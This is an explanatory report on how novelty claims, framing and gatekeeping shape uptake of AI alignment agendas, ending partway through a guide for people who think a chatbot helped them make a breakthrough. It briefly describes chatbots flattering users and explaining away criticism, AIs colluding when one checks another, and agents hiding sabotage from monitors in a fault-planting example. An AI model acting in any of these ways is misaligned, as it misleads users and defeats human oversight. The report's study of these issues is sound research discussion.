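# How novelty claims and framing affect whether alignment research agendas are taken up

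## What a novelty claim is and where alignment agendas are judged

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. It is narrower than AI safety, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines as the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including organisational controls and government standards.

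Alignment researchers cannot settle many of their disagreements by experiment. As Navaie points out, nobody can ethically test a dangerous system until it fails, so the evidence stays sparse and indirect. People who judge a new proposal therefore rely a lot on reading it, and much of what they read first is the author's account of what is new and how it relates to other work. Some people in the field think the field ignores good proposals from outsiders, some think most neglected proposals deserve to be neglected, and some think novelty claims already get too much reward.

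In this report, a research agenda is a stated problem, an approach to it and a reason to think the approach will help, meant to guide several years of work. In an invented example, a company runs thousands of AI agents and its staff can read only part of what the agents produce, so nobody knows how much sabotage or error gets past the checkers. A small group proposes to plant known faults in the agents' work and count how many the checkers find. If the checkers find 60 of 100 planted faults and also 30 real ones, there are probably about 30/0.6 = 50 real faults, which leaves about 20 uncaught. The group expects this to help because a company can track the number of uncaught faults and try to reduce it. The estimate depends on the planted faults being about as hard to find as the real ones, and the years of work would go into making them so.

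### What authors claim as new

A novelty claim is an author's statement that a problem, method, result or viewpoint is new. For example, a group might test the checkers of AI agents by planting faults, and find that the checkers miss 40% of the faults. It could claim that how much checkers miss is a new problem, that planting faults is a new method, that the 40% miss rate is a new result, or that treating oversight as estimating an error rate, rather than catching every fault, is a new viewpoint.

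These claims fail in different ways. One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim to a new method, and this one would be easy to refute, because software engineers have planted bugs in programs since the 1970s to estimate how many they have missed, a practice called error seeding. If the group did not know this, its method is a reinvention, meaning something presented as new that was already in print, usually under another name. The result could still be new, since we can infer little about AI agents from error seeding in ordinary software. A claim to a new viewpoint is the hardest to settle, because a critic can nearly always find an earlier remark that resembles it and the author can nearly always find a difference. An argument over whether an agenda is "really new" can go on for a long time when one side is thinking of the method and the other of the viewpoint.

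Framing is the choice of words, comparisons and opponents with which an author presents the same content. The group could open its paper in at least these ways:

- As an extension: "Existing monitoring schemes report how many faults reviewers found. We add an estimate of how many they missed."
- As a synthesis: "Software testers and people who monitor AI agents have worked on one problem without reading each other. We join the two."
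- As a refutation: "The field rates monitors by what they catch. That number tells us nothing about safety, and plans built on it will fail."

The experiments would be identical in all three cases, but the framing changes who has a stake in the paper. The extension is relevant only to people who already work on monitoring, and the synthesis requires a reader who knows two literatures. The refutation gives particular researchers a reason to reply, but also to be annoyed. It is an example of contrarian framing, which presents a proposal as a correction of what the field believes or does. Promotional language is a separate choice, since any of the three openings could praise the work itself with words such as "unprecedented" or "groundbreaking".

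Authors in other disciplines routinely make such choices. *Constructing Opportunities for Contribution* (Locke and Golden-Biddle, 1997) analysed the introductions of 82 qualitative studies from two leading management journals. Some introductions drew together lines of work that rarely cited one another, some described steady progress by researchers who shared a theory, and some described a field at odds with itself. Each arrangement left an opening for the author's own contribution. Locke and Golden-Biddle wrote that each study places itself in a literature "of its own making", and they did not consider this fraudulent. Their sample contains only articles that editors had accepted, so it cannot be used to determine which arrangement works best.

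### Why science asks for novelty

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic explanation in a 1957 paper on priority disputes, which are disagreements over who had an idea or result first. Scientists must give their findings away for others to use, and they keep only the credit for being first. Recognition for originality is therefore science's main reward, and people fight for it. Merton noticed that otherwise modest scientists joined these fights, as did friends and bystanders with nothing to gain. He inferred that vanity was not the only cause, and that the onlookers believed someone had broken an institutional rule of science.

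If originality earns the reward, a paper has to show it, and there is a standard way to do so. In 1990 the linguist John Swales described this pattern, which he called "create a research space". The writer first establishes a territory by showing that a topic matters and reviewing what others have done, then opens a niche in it, and finally fills the niche with the present work. The UMass writing guide *Typical Research Genre Structure* lists Swales's four ways of opening the niche: counter-claiming, indicating a gap, raising a question and continuing a tradition. Only counter-claiming requires the writer to say that somebody was wrong. In *Introductions to RA*, a textbook version of the scheme, Swales marks the niche as obligatory and the claim that the topic is important as optional. Students who are taught to write this way learn that an introduction is incomplete unless it identifies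 some shortfall in earlier work.

In *The Construction of Novelty in Computer Science Papers*, Luzón Marco (2000) studied 30 papers from ten journals and found that the gap they claimed to fill was usually in technology, not knowledge. The writers named an existing tool, listed its drawbacks and offered a better one. In one example, they call the colour histogram the most popular index for searching images, then describe its faults one by one. Readers can easily check this kind of claim when the new tool can be run against the old one on the same images. An alignment researcher who writes that current methods will fail on much more capable systems is also arguing from the faults of existing methods, but gives readers much less to check.

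The rhetoricians David Kaufer and Cheryl Geisler asked in 1989 what makes a statement new. As Luzón Marco summarises them, the author has to represent what the community already agrees on, make systematic claims against some part of it, support those claims with an argument, and expect credit for the result. On this account, an idea is new relative to a particular community's consensus. An author who misdescribes that consensus therefore damages the novelty claim before the argument begins, even if the idea is good.

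Editors appear to want novelty claims stated explicitly. Locke and Golden-Biddle cite a 1995 study of manuscript review by Beyer, Chanove and Fox, in which reviewers at the final stage looked more favourably on articles whose authors explicitly claimed novelty or disconfirming evidence. This is a correlation from one discipline, and the articles that made these claims may also have had more new findings to report.

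### The places that judge alignment agendas

Kaufer and Geisler's account is harder to apply to alignment, where an author faces several communities with different ideas of what everyone already knows. Until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment as fringe, and the people who cared about it built their own institutions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call the result an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied it through web forums and career advising, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They mainly argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. The people who assess a newcomer's argument may therefore also be the people who recruit, advise and award prizes.

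In December 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a forum of the rationalist community where moderators screen newcomers' first posts. Readers on both forums respond quickly and at length. A post can do well without an experiment if it interests and persuades whoever happens to read it.

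Large AI companies also screen papers before release. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour. Researchers then avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account of one company. If it is typical, some agendas are dropped before anyone outside the company can judge them.

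The few funders of alignment research have to decide before there are results, so they compare a plan and a person with other uses of the money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer. Fellowships choose people at an earlier stage. The best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, bringing its admission rate close to Harvard's. An applicant with their own agenda presumably needs a mentor who likes it.

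Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML come closest to what Swales described. Their reviewers judge a paper against the published literature and usually expect experiments. The reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and review takes about three months at even the fastest conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of the non-profit Apollo Research considers that very long for frontier research. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided these venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

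So LessWrong readers could reasonably welcome the fault-planting group's method as new, while a conference reviewer with a background in software testing could reasonably dismiss it as fifty years old. Researchers in natural language processing already complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, "rediscover" existing methods.

Several readers of the article thought it too harsh. One replied to Transformer that most MATS scholars do publish at a main conference. Another called the criticism a few years out of date and said that many kinds of organisations now do the work, from government institutes to start-ups. Neither gave figures, but the second point is plausible, and a field with more kinds of judges gives an author more chances, though how many more depends on how much the judges overlap. Transformer reports that funders, laboratory staff and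 non-profit researchers often share offices, friends and former employers. Several rejections are weaker evidence against an agenda when the people giving them talk to one another.

Acquaintance matters most at triage, the quick first decision on whether a proposal gets a careful reading. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, told Transformer that it is much easier to deal with someone he already knows. Of the others, he said, "They're literally a random person from the internet." He was talking about hiring, but a reader with forty unread posts is in much the same position. An unfamiliar agenda, meaning one whose concepts, methods or authors most of the people judging it do not know, lacks the advantage of acquaintance at triage.

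### Engagement and how to measure it

Engagement means responding to a proposal's content with a critique, a reply, a replication, a citation that uses the idea, or funding after review. Uptake goes further and means that other people build on the agenda. Both are hard to count, so people use substitute measures.

Karma, the score that LessWrong readers give a post by voting, is the quickest form of judgement. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how the forum discusses AI risk, a user's vote counts for more as they gain standing. The score therefore leans towards the opinion of established members. It also depends on how many people saw the post, and people can vote without understanding the argument or intending to use it.

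A paper can draw comments without anyone discussing its claims. When a user linked the paper by Ahmed and colleagues on LessWrong, one commenter complained that the introduction came in large blocks of text and that its main point was hard to find. The user replied that it was not their paper, and a third comment was about reformatting abstracts. None of the three discussed the paper's claim that the forum's readers belong to a self-reinforcing community.

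Academic studies usually measure uptake by citations, which miss a great deal in alignment. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and included preprints only by following up influential ones. It acknowledges that preprints are often the first outlet for safety research and that the forums are central to parts of the field. An agenda that appeared only in forum posts could shape several researchers' work and barely register in such a count. Citations can also overstate uptake, because many are courtesies in a list of related work.

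A written critique is much better evidence that somebody read the proposal. But critics tend to pick proposals that are already prominent, so a lack of critiques may mean that nobody disagreed or that nobody looked. A grant shows that a reviewer was willing to spend money on a proposal, but a refusal is hard to interpret. One of Transformer's readers mentioned a £15 million programme of the UK's AI Security Institute that could pay for only half the projects it wanted to fund. If that is right, the programme turned down projects it wanted to fund as well as ones it didn't.

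Replication would be the most informative check, and it seems to be rare. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its central claim. The upper end of his confidence interval for the share of papers that cite one is about 28%. The sample is small and had a single coder, and the method counts only checks cited in the paper itself, so it would miss replications published later.

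### Ignored, rejected, refuted

Authors whose proposals are not taken up often describe every outcome as neglect, but the differences between outcomes matter. An agenda has been ignored if nobody responded to its content. Perhaps nobody saw it, or a reader set it aside after a quick look, or several people read it to the end and none thought a reply worth the time. The author cannot tell which of these happened, so learns nothing about what to fix.

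Rejection with reasons is different because it can show that the funder engaged with the agenda. Suppose a funder turns down the fault-planting group because planted faults will be easier to spot than real ones, making the estimate of what the checkers miss too low. The group can then try to make its planted faults harder to spot, and nobody has yet shown that the agenda fails. Funders can also reject an agenda for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a lack of money or a topic outside the programme.

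Refuting an agenda takes a demonstration that it fails or a proof that one of its premises is wrong. If another team ran the scheme against AI agents trained to hide sabotage, and the checkers caught 60% of the planted faults but only 5% of the sabotage, the central assumption would be false for the case that matters most. Very few alignment agendas have been refuted, partly because refutation takes much more effort than a polite refusal.

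The first two outcomes can include two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a good agenda that people rejected or ignored. A novelty penalty is a lower rating given to a proposal because it is novel, with its quality held equal. Nobody can identify either mistake from a single case, because being ignored looks the same whether an agenda is good or bad. To find a novelty penalty, a researcher needs many proposals, a measure of how new each one is and an independent measure of how good it is.

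## The case that good unfamiliar agendas are being ignored

Single cases cannot settle whether the field is losing good ideas, so people who think it is mostly argue that researchers have tried only a small part of what might work, and that funding, hiring and habit keep them working on that part.

### Many shots on goal

AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, announced its alignment work in December 2023. It had previously put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, and it agreed with anyone who might think it didn't belong in alignment. It argued that researchers have explored little of the vast space of plausible research directions, and that the leading agendas may have reached a local maximum, where every small change makes an approach worse even though a quite different approach would be better. Refining those agendas would then never lead to the better approach,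 so AE Studio proposed to pursue many neglected approaches at once.

A footnote gives the argument as a formula. If there are m neglected approaches, each with a small, independent probability p of being crucial to solving alignment, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − (1 − p)^m. That chance is about 63% for 100 approaches at 1% each, and over 99% for 1,000.

AE Studio calls this model highly simplified, and its result depends heavily on the inputs. If each of the 100 approaches has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is less than 10%. The result depends just as much on the approaches being independent. Suppose all 100 rest on one premise, such as that mechanisms from the human brain will carry over to AI, and that this premise has a 10% chance of being true. If each approach has a 10% chance of working when the premise holds and no chance otherwise, its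 overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one works falls from 63% to about 10%. Several of AE Studio's ten examples do draw on neuroscience. The formula also leaves out what existing agendas would lose if researchers left them to make serious attempts at 100 others.

The company also guessed at why researchers neglect its favourite approach, which is to reproduce in AI the brain mechanisms behind empathy and other prosocial behaviour. It suspects that they confuse this approach with the claim that advanced AI will resemble a brain, and that people trained in mathematics and computer science learn little cognitive science. If so, researchers screen out good ideas because they mistake them for bad ones. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a company that wanted to do the neglected work.

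### Whether researchers think the field covers enough

AE Studio then surveyed alignment researchers, and in May 2024 its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported answers from about 125 of them. Nearly all had responded to posts on LessWrong or on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that many people in alignment come from. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each respondent with a current grant for alignment work.

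Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, first for their own view and later for what they thought the community believed. They generally disagreed that current research is on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and that it covers the space of plausible approaches well. More than 55% agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. AE Studio had a language model summarise the free-text answers, which included complaints that the field was insular, followed a few thought leaders and might reward good communication over research progress. In the comments, a representative of the MATS fellowship added that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms.

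But the same respondents rated broad research directions too. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and less enthusiastic about theory, where AE Studio expected most neglected approaches to fall. So they thought something was missing but didn't think much of the alternatives. These answers are consistent with a field that overlooks good ideas, but also with one that has examined the alternatives and found them weak.

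One reader had started the survey, found it long and given up. This reader thought that busy people would not bother with a little-known for-profit newcomer, so the respondents would be mostly junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of them had funding, that about 75% had done the work for over a year, and that they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR and some twenty other organisations. It added that $40 for 15 minutes works out to $160 an hour.

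The reply shows that working researchers took part, but one respondent is enough to put a laboratory on the list. It also reports that 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, which could mean that the sample was senior or that there are many very small organisations. People who already thought the field was missing something may also have been more willing to answer a company known for saying so.

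### Productive mistakes

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) gives a reason to support agendas that one expects to fail. Adam Shimi, then at the alignment start-up Conjecture, wrote that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but that the field was making progress anyway. In his view, science advances mostly through ideas that are wrong as a whole but contain a useful part. For example, Copernicus's system at first predicted planetary positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. The mathematician Goro Shimura said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". A conjecture the two formulated together later led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

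Shimi wanted readers to approach a strange proposal the way the investor Paul Graham approaches an unimpressive start-up, by asking what great thing it might be the first step towards. He went through seven alignment agendas this way, giving his doubts about each and then what he thought it had already contributed. He also argued that each angle on a problem has diminishing returns, so ten copies of the best researcher would make fewer discoveries than ten people who draw on different kinds of evidence.

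A commenter agreed that many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but replied that many bad ideas did too. This seriously weakens the argument, because Shimi's historical examples are all ideas that worked out, so we can't use them to estimate how often odd ideas succeed. The commenter also pointed out that an odd idea in ordinary science succeeds if it solves any important problem, whereas alignment researchers need a solution to one particular problem. Shimi himself thought they might have only 5 to 15 years to find it.

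Shimi did not want to support every agenda. He noted that the seven researchers all understood the basic problems of the field, and their agendas already had readers on the Alignment Forum. An unknown author may understand those problems equally well, but can't show that until someone reads the proposal. Within a week of the post, Conjecture announced Refine, an incubator for unusual research bets.

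### Work with results that are easy to show

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field rewards researchers for choosing easy problems. He compared these researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks selection can produce this pattern even if funders read proposals fairly.

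In his example, Alice and Bob are new to the field. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides for a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The funders can measure his output but not whether it makes human survival more likely. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be working on problems that yield quick results.

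Wentworth added that individuals who see no way into a hard problem turn to an easier one within seconds and find a justification afterwards. He also described the head of an AI company who hears two theories of AI risk and adopts the one that lets the company keep racing. As a remedy, he proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community.

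This selection would hurt most unfamiliar agendas, since new concepts and methods take longer to produce results. But it would also hurt familiar agendas that are hard, such as Alice's. Wentworth assumed that most of the field is working on the wrong problems and referred readers to other posts for the argument. He acknowledged that under his selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. So the model can explain how a field would come to work on the wrong problems, but it is not evidence that alignment has done so.

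The researcher Leo Gao gave the best reply in the comments. He agreed that much alignment work fits the streetlight description, but said that most work in every field is poor and some fields advance quickly anyway. He estimated that at least 90% of NeurIPS papers contribute nothing to general AI. He also recalled language and vision researchers who had insisted that neural networks were only matching surface patterns, and that work on them was therefore not progress toward real understanding. He said they were wrong, partly because progress on a hard problem often does not look like a direct attack on it.

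Wentworth answered that he was complaining about which work becomes popular, and that in alignment it is the poor work. Gao said that the same had been true of AI capabilities. Many academics disliked GPT-2, hardly anyone noticed an early paper on scaling laws, and researchers looked down on simply making models larger because it wasn't novel. I think the example supports both of their points.

A field can ignore its most important idea for years, as Wentworth fears, and still take it up later. Scaling was eventually taken up because anyone could see that larger models worked better, and a neglected alignment idea would need a comparably clear test.

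A later reviewer of the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. Some researchers have also become more confident in fixing failures as they appear. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says alignment is easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from the failures. If he is right, quick results are a good guide to what to work on next, and Wentworth's complaint is much weaker.

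### Why a community might want people on the worse option

Philosophers of science have studied when some researchers should pursue an approach that everybody considers inferior. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so none of them tries the models, and the structure remains unknown. Kitcher's real example is continental drift, which geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to have ruled out by showing that no force could move the continents. He thinks geology was better off because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea.

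Kitcher worked out when a community of N chemists should split between two methods. In one version, n chemists give a method a success probability of p(1 − e^(−kn)), which rises quickly and then levels off. Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k is the rate at which either method responds to extra people. If p₁ and p₂ are the values of p for the better and worse methods, the community should split whenever e^(−kN) < p₂/p₁. The left side is the share of the better method's potential that would remain unused if everybody worked on it. So a method one tenth as promising deserves some people only if the whole community could bring the leading method to within 10% of its ceiling.

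For example, 100 chemists might have to choose between two methods whose chances of success have ceilings of 50% and 5%. If k is 0.05, the best split is 73 to 27, which raises the overall chance of success from 49.7% to 52.4%. If k is 0.02, everyone should stay on the leading method. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. Splitting is then best if the community has more people than it takes to saturate the better method. Otherwise everyone should work on that method.

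In Kitcher's model, the chemists know the prospects of each method and can recognise a correct answer. Alignment researchers disagree about the prospects of different approaches, and often cannot tell whether a proposal would work on much more capable systems. Extra approaches might therefore produce a good answer that nobody recognises. It is also unclear whether the leading agendas are close to the limit of what they can achieve.

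Competition for credit might spread researchers well across approaches without a planner, since a scientist on a less crowded approach has a better chance of being first. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of a research project, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon found this mechanism fragile, because slightly weakening two assumptions in the models of Kitcher and Michael Strevens changed how the models behaved. This strengthens the case that neglect can persist, because it removes a reason to expect researchers to spread out on their own.

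In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled how a community can drop the better option by accident. Each scientist chooses between two methods with unknown success rates, tries the one that currently looks better and shares the results with colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs and chooses again. If everybody sees every result, an unlucky run with the better method can lead them all to abandon it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. If scientists hear from only a few colleagues, some will miss the unlucky run, keep using the method and eventually produce enough evidence to convince the others to return to it.

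Zollman's example was research on the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later revived the theory and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Other philosophers have doubted that the history of science contains many such cases.

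Alignment researchers who read the same forums and share offices resemble Zollman's closely connected community. However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows that fewer connections help only in some settings of the model, mainly those in which the better option is hard to identify. Alignment probably meets that condition, but the model also makes the more basic assumption that scientists get noisy but unbiased evidence of how well each method works, and alignment researchers may not. If a method works on today's models and would fail on later ones, more trials today won't reveal the mistake. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that the mechanisms that keep options open can delay agreement on a theory that works.

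Currie (2019) argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that research on threats to human survival particularly needs unconventional work. He distinguishes cold searches, which explore solutions close to familiar ones, from hot searches, which jump to distant ones. He thinks modern science encourages cold searches because peer reviewers control grants, large funders want goals stated in advance, and scientists who consider radical ideas risk their reputations. Existential risks, in his view, call for hot searches because they have no precedent, involve systems that are hard to isolate, and leave researchers unsure which questions to ask.

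Alignment fits part of this description. It has few funders and no past case of losing control to a superhuman AI. But authors can post on forums without peer review, and researchers can now study some forms of misalignment in existing models. Currie also conceded that his definition of creativity does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one, the distinction a funder would most need when judging many unfamiliar proposals.

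### Barriers to an unfamiliar method

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) examined research with human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. These methods are old in other disciplines but unfamiliar to many AI safety researchers. The team surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through a conference, and interviewed 17. Across disciplines, respondents valued this research more than they practised it.

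Respondents rated, from 0 to 4, how much various barriers had affected them. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, compared with 1.6 for uncertainty about methods and 0.93 for effects on their careers. One interviewee could not run a $300,000 study after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

Technical researchers saw less advantage in human methods than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated least across disciplines. Some of their doubts were reasonable, since interviewees from several disciplines criticised existing human studies as badly designed. Other barriers had less to do with quality. Some mentors opposed human research, and one doctoral student planned to include it in a thesis that would still look like standard AI research. Another interviewee thought safety researchers might find work on human-computer interaction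 more appealing if its authors changed its wording and stated motivation.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were probably already favourable to human research, and everyone on the team has done such research. Still, the ratings suggest that a field can value a method and yet neglect it, mainly because it is slow and expensive. Better framing might persuade a sceptical mentor, but the researcher would still need funding for the study.

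### What must be true for this view to hold

A large unexplored space is not enough to show that the field ignores good agendas. At least four other things have to be true:

- Some unexplored approaches have a real chance of working, and those chances do not all depend on the same doubtful premise.
- Extra people would achieve more on some of these approaches than on the leading agendas. AE Studio's respondents doubted that current work covers enough, but they did not compare the value of one more researcher in each place.
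- Funders and readers drop good agendas for reasons unrelated to quality, such as an unknown author or slow results. Wentworth and Bo and colleagues describe ways this could happen, and experiments on the novelty penalty test one of them.
- Someone can recognise a good agenda, if not at triage then after a year or two of work.

The harder it is to judge alignment proposals, the more likely it is that the field has discarded good ones. But this difficulty is also a problem for people who want to fund many more approaches, because it makes it harder for a funder who backs a hundred unfamiliar agendas to know which to continue.

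## The case that most neglect is deserved

People who defend the field's habits start with how long reading takes. Suppose an experienced researcher needs two hours to read an unfamiliar agenda properly, and one agenda in a batch of 100 is good. Reading them all takes 200 hours. If the researcher instead looks at each for two minutes and reads only the ten that look best, this takes about 23 hours. Even if the researcher rejects the good agenda at the first look half the time, that is about 47 hours per good agenda found, less than a quarter of the time needed when reading everything. These numbers are invented, but triage saves time per good agenda found over a wide range of them.

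On this view, a researcher who closes a proposal after two minutes has guessed, without finding a mistake in it, that the next two hours would be better spent on something else. The researcher doesn't reply because explaining this to the author would take even more time.

Most neglect can be deserved even if the field loses good ideas. If 1,000 proposals get no reply and ten are good, 99% of the neglect is deserved, but the field still loses ten good agendas. So the two sides disagree mainly about how many good agendas are neglected and how much work it would take to find them.

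### The same few schemes

AE Studio's case for pursuing many neglected approaches depends on those approaches being independent. John Wentworth thinks the field works on the wrong problems, but he argued in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) that newcomers' ideas are far from independent. He was answering people who wanted to fund nearly everyone who asked. They reasoned, as venture capitalists do, that a few researchers produce most of the value and funders can't pick them out in advance, so funders should make many uncorrelated bets.

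Wentworth's impression, which he called subjective and tentative, was that most newcomers propose training an AI to help align AI. The AI might interpret another AI's internals, point out problems in another AI's plan, or help people design an aligned system. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggest some version of this first.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that these ideas were reasonable but were "entire research topics unto themselves" and not solutions. For example, before one AI can be used to look for problems in another's plan, researchers have to work out how to train the checker when people can't tell whether its objections are correct, how to stop the two AIs from colluding, and how to notice what the checker misses. A newcomer who proposes this scheme in a page has named a research topic without solving any of these problems.

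Hubinger's description has held up better than Wentworth's title. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to build an automated alignment researcher, and using AI to help align AI is now a major line of work at the leading companies. But the newcomers of 2022 would have added little to it. Researchers already knew the idea but had not yet done the years of work needed to make it function. A field can therefore be right to ignore a proposal whose central idea is good.

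Others in the thread thought the field dismisses ideas too easily. One worried that people drop ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work. Wentworth answered that a critic who names one way a scheme fails usually means the scheme would break under a class of surprises, and that a new domain always brings surprises. The researcher Quintin Pope was not convinced, because he thought it very hard to reason correctly without experiments. He agreed that rewarding an AI for making people smile was a terrible idea, but said nobody had given him a clear account of why it must fail.

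Wentworth's reply to Pope is a clear example of the scarce-attention argument. In a field this young, nobody can prove that an idea fails, but people can decide what to work on without that proof. If an idea looks unlikely to work, perhaps one or two people should examine it and everyone else should move on. That seems right, provided one or two people do examine it, but nobody is responsible for making sure that they do.

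Another commenter, Radford Neal, saw a risk in teaching newcomers why the common ideas fail. If a mentor says that some obstacle will stop an idea from working, the newcomer may never notice if the obstacle isn't real. Wentworth said that for this reason he gives his mentees little feedback on their ideas and has them look for holes in their own plans among peers. He also wanted funders to pay for getting newcomers past their first ideas, and he thought the MATS fellowship had saved its median participant about three years.

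### How the forums filter newcomers

In 2023, as interest in AI brought many more people to LessWrong, the moderators who screen newcomers' first posts and comments began rejecting some with an explanation and publishing what they rejected. LessWrong's *Rejected Content Section* (2023) explains that letting weak posts through for readers to vote on wastes many people's time, while blocking them privately leaves the decision to a few fallible moderators who often disagree with each other. A public log lets moderators block posts while others check their judgement. Authors who disagree with a rejection can message the moderators, raise the case in a monthly open thread or write a post about moderation policy.

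The moderators choose from a set of standard reasons, including these:

- The post is low in quality or covers introductory material on AI. Posts on AI have to meet "a pretty high bar", for example by making a new and interesting point or bringing new evidence.
- The author doesn't address earlier discussion that most readers know, or argues against a position without making clear who holds it.
- The opening doesn't make the main point clear.
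- The reasoning is muddled, the premises are strange and unjustified, or the author misunderstands the basics of the topic, such as how language models work.

An unclear opening or a missing link to earlier work is a failure of framing, which an author can often fix without changing the idea. A moderator with thirty submissions to get through will act on these failures because they are quick to spot.

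In mid-2025, LessWrong's *Moderation Log* displayed ten recently rejected posts. Moderators had turned down seven for relying on a language model and one because they couldn't be sure that a person had written it. They had marked the other two "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". One of those two was billed as "a new paradigm for evaluating AI reasoning". The moderators were unusually candid in using this label, which means that they couldn't easily judge the post, not that they found it wrong. Because the log is public, researchers could search it for good ideas that the moderators missed.

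The Alignment Forum, which the same team runs, is much harder to enter. It has 50 to 100 members, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, which dates from 2021 and was still up in November 2026. Members can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify. The administrators are likely to offer membership only after several members are excited about someone's work, and the usual route is to write a lot of good posts on LessWrong first.

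Non-members can submit a post for review. The administrators promise a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if they reject it. In the meantime, the post appears on LessWrong. According to a comment under the FAQ, the purpose is to let researchers trust that everything on the forum will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives".

### Fluent proposals at almost no cost

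Before chatbots, writing a long proposal in fluent technical prose took many hours, and the writer usually knew something about the field. Suppose 1% of proposals are good, and 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones look technically fluent. A fluent proposal then has about a 7.5% chance of being good, so fluency is a useful reason to read on. Once chatbots make 80% of the bad ones look fluent too, that chance falls to 1%, the same as for any other proposal, and fluency no longer helps readers find the good ones.

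In July 2025, LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were describing some emergent, recursive process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague counted an average of about 8 a day over the previous month, up from less than one. The team had about 30 new users to process each morning, and Raemon thought they rejected more than half, and probably more than three quarters, as AI-written. The increase came partly from chatbots recommending the site. When another user asked several chatbots where to publish such work, all of them suggested LessWrong.

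Eight months later, Raemon reported fewer submissions about awakened chatbots and more that looked like real research. Typically the author and ChatGPT had spent months on experiments, removing parts of a model or altering its internal activity, but didn't explain why the results should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether some of these posts were legitimate. There were fewer obvious cases, but each of the others took longer to judge.

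*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, one of two guides that forum members wrote for people in this position, appeared in July 2025 at Raemon's request. It explains that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and that the models become very good at inferring what a particular user wants to hear. One of its warning signs is that the user and the chatbot have discovered a new framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion. A paper written with a chatbot reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless, so people who have read dozens of worthless ones give up at the first signs of AI style. A note explaining that this case is different doesn't help, because many of the worthless papers include one too. The guide advises writing without any AI help, reducing the idea to a few sentences and showing it to other people.

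The second guide, from September 2025, offers tests. The LessWrong user eggsyntax, in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, asks people who believe that they have made a discovery to do the following:

1. Give the work to a leading model that has no memory of earlier conversations, and decide beforehand how much weight its answer will get. The prompt hides the fact that the user is the author, since models tend to flatter authors. It asks how valid and how new the work is, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether this is real research or a case of someone being fooled. The author shouldn't take a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.
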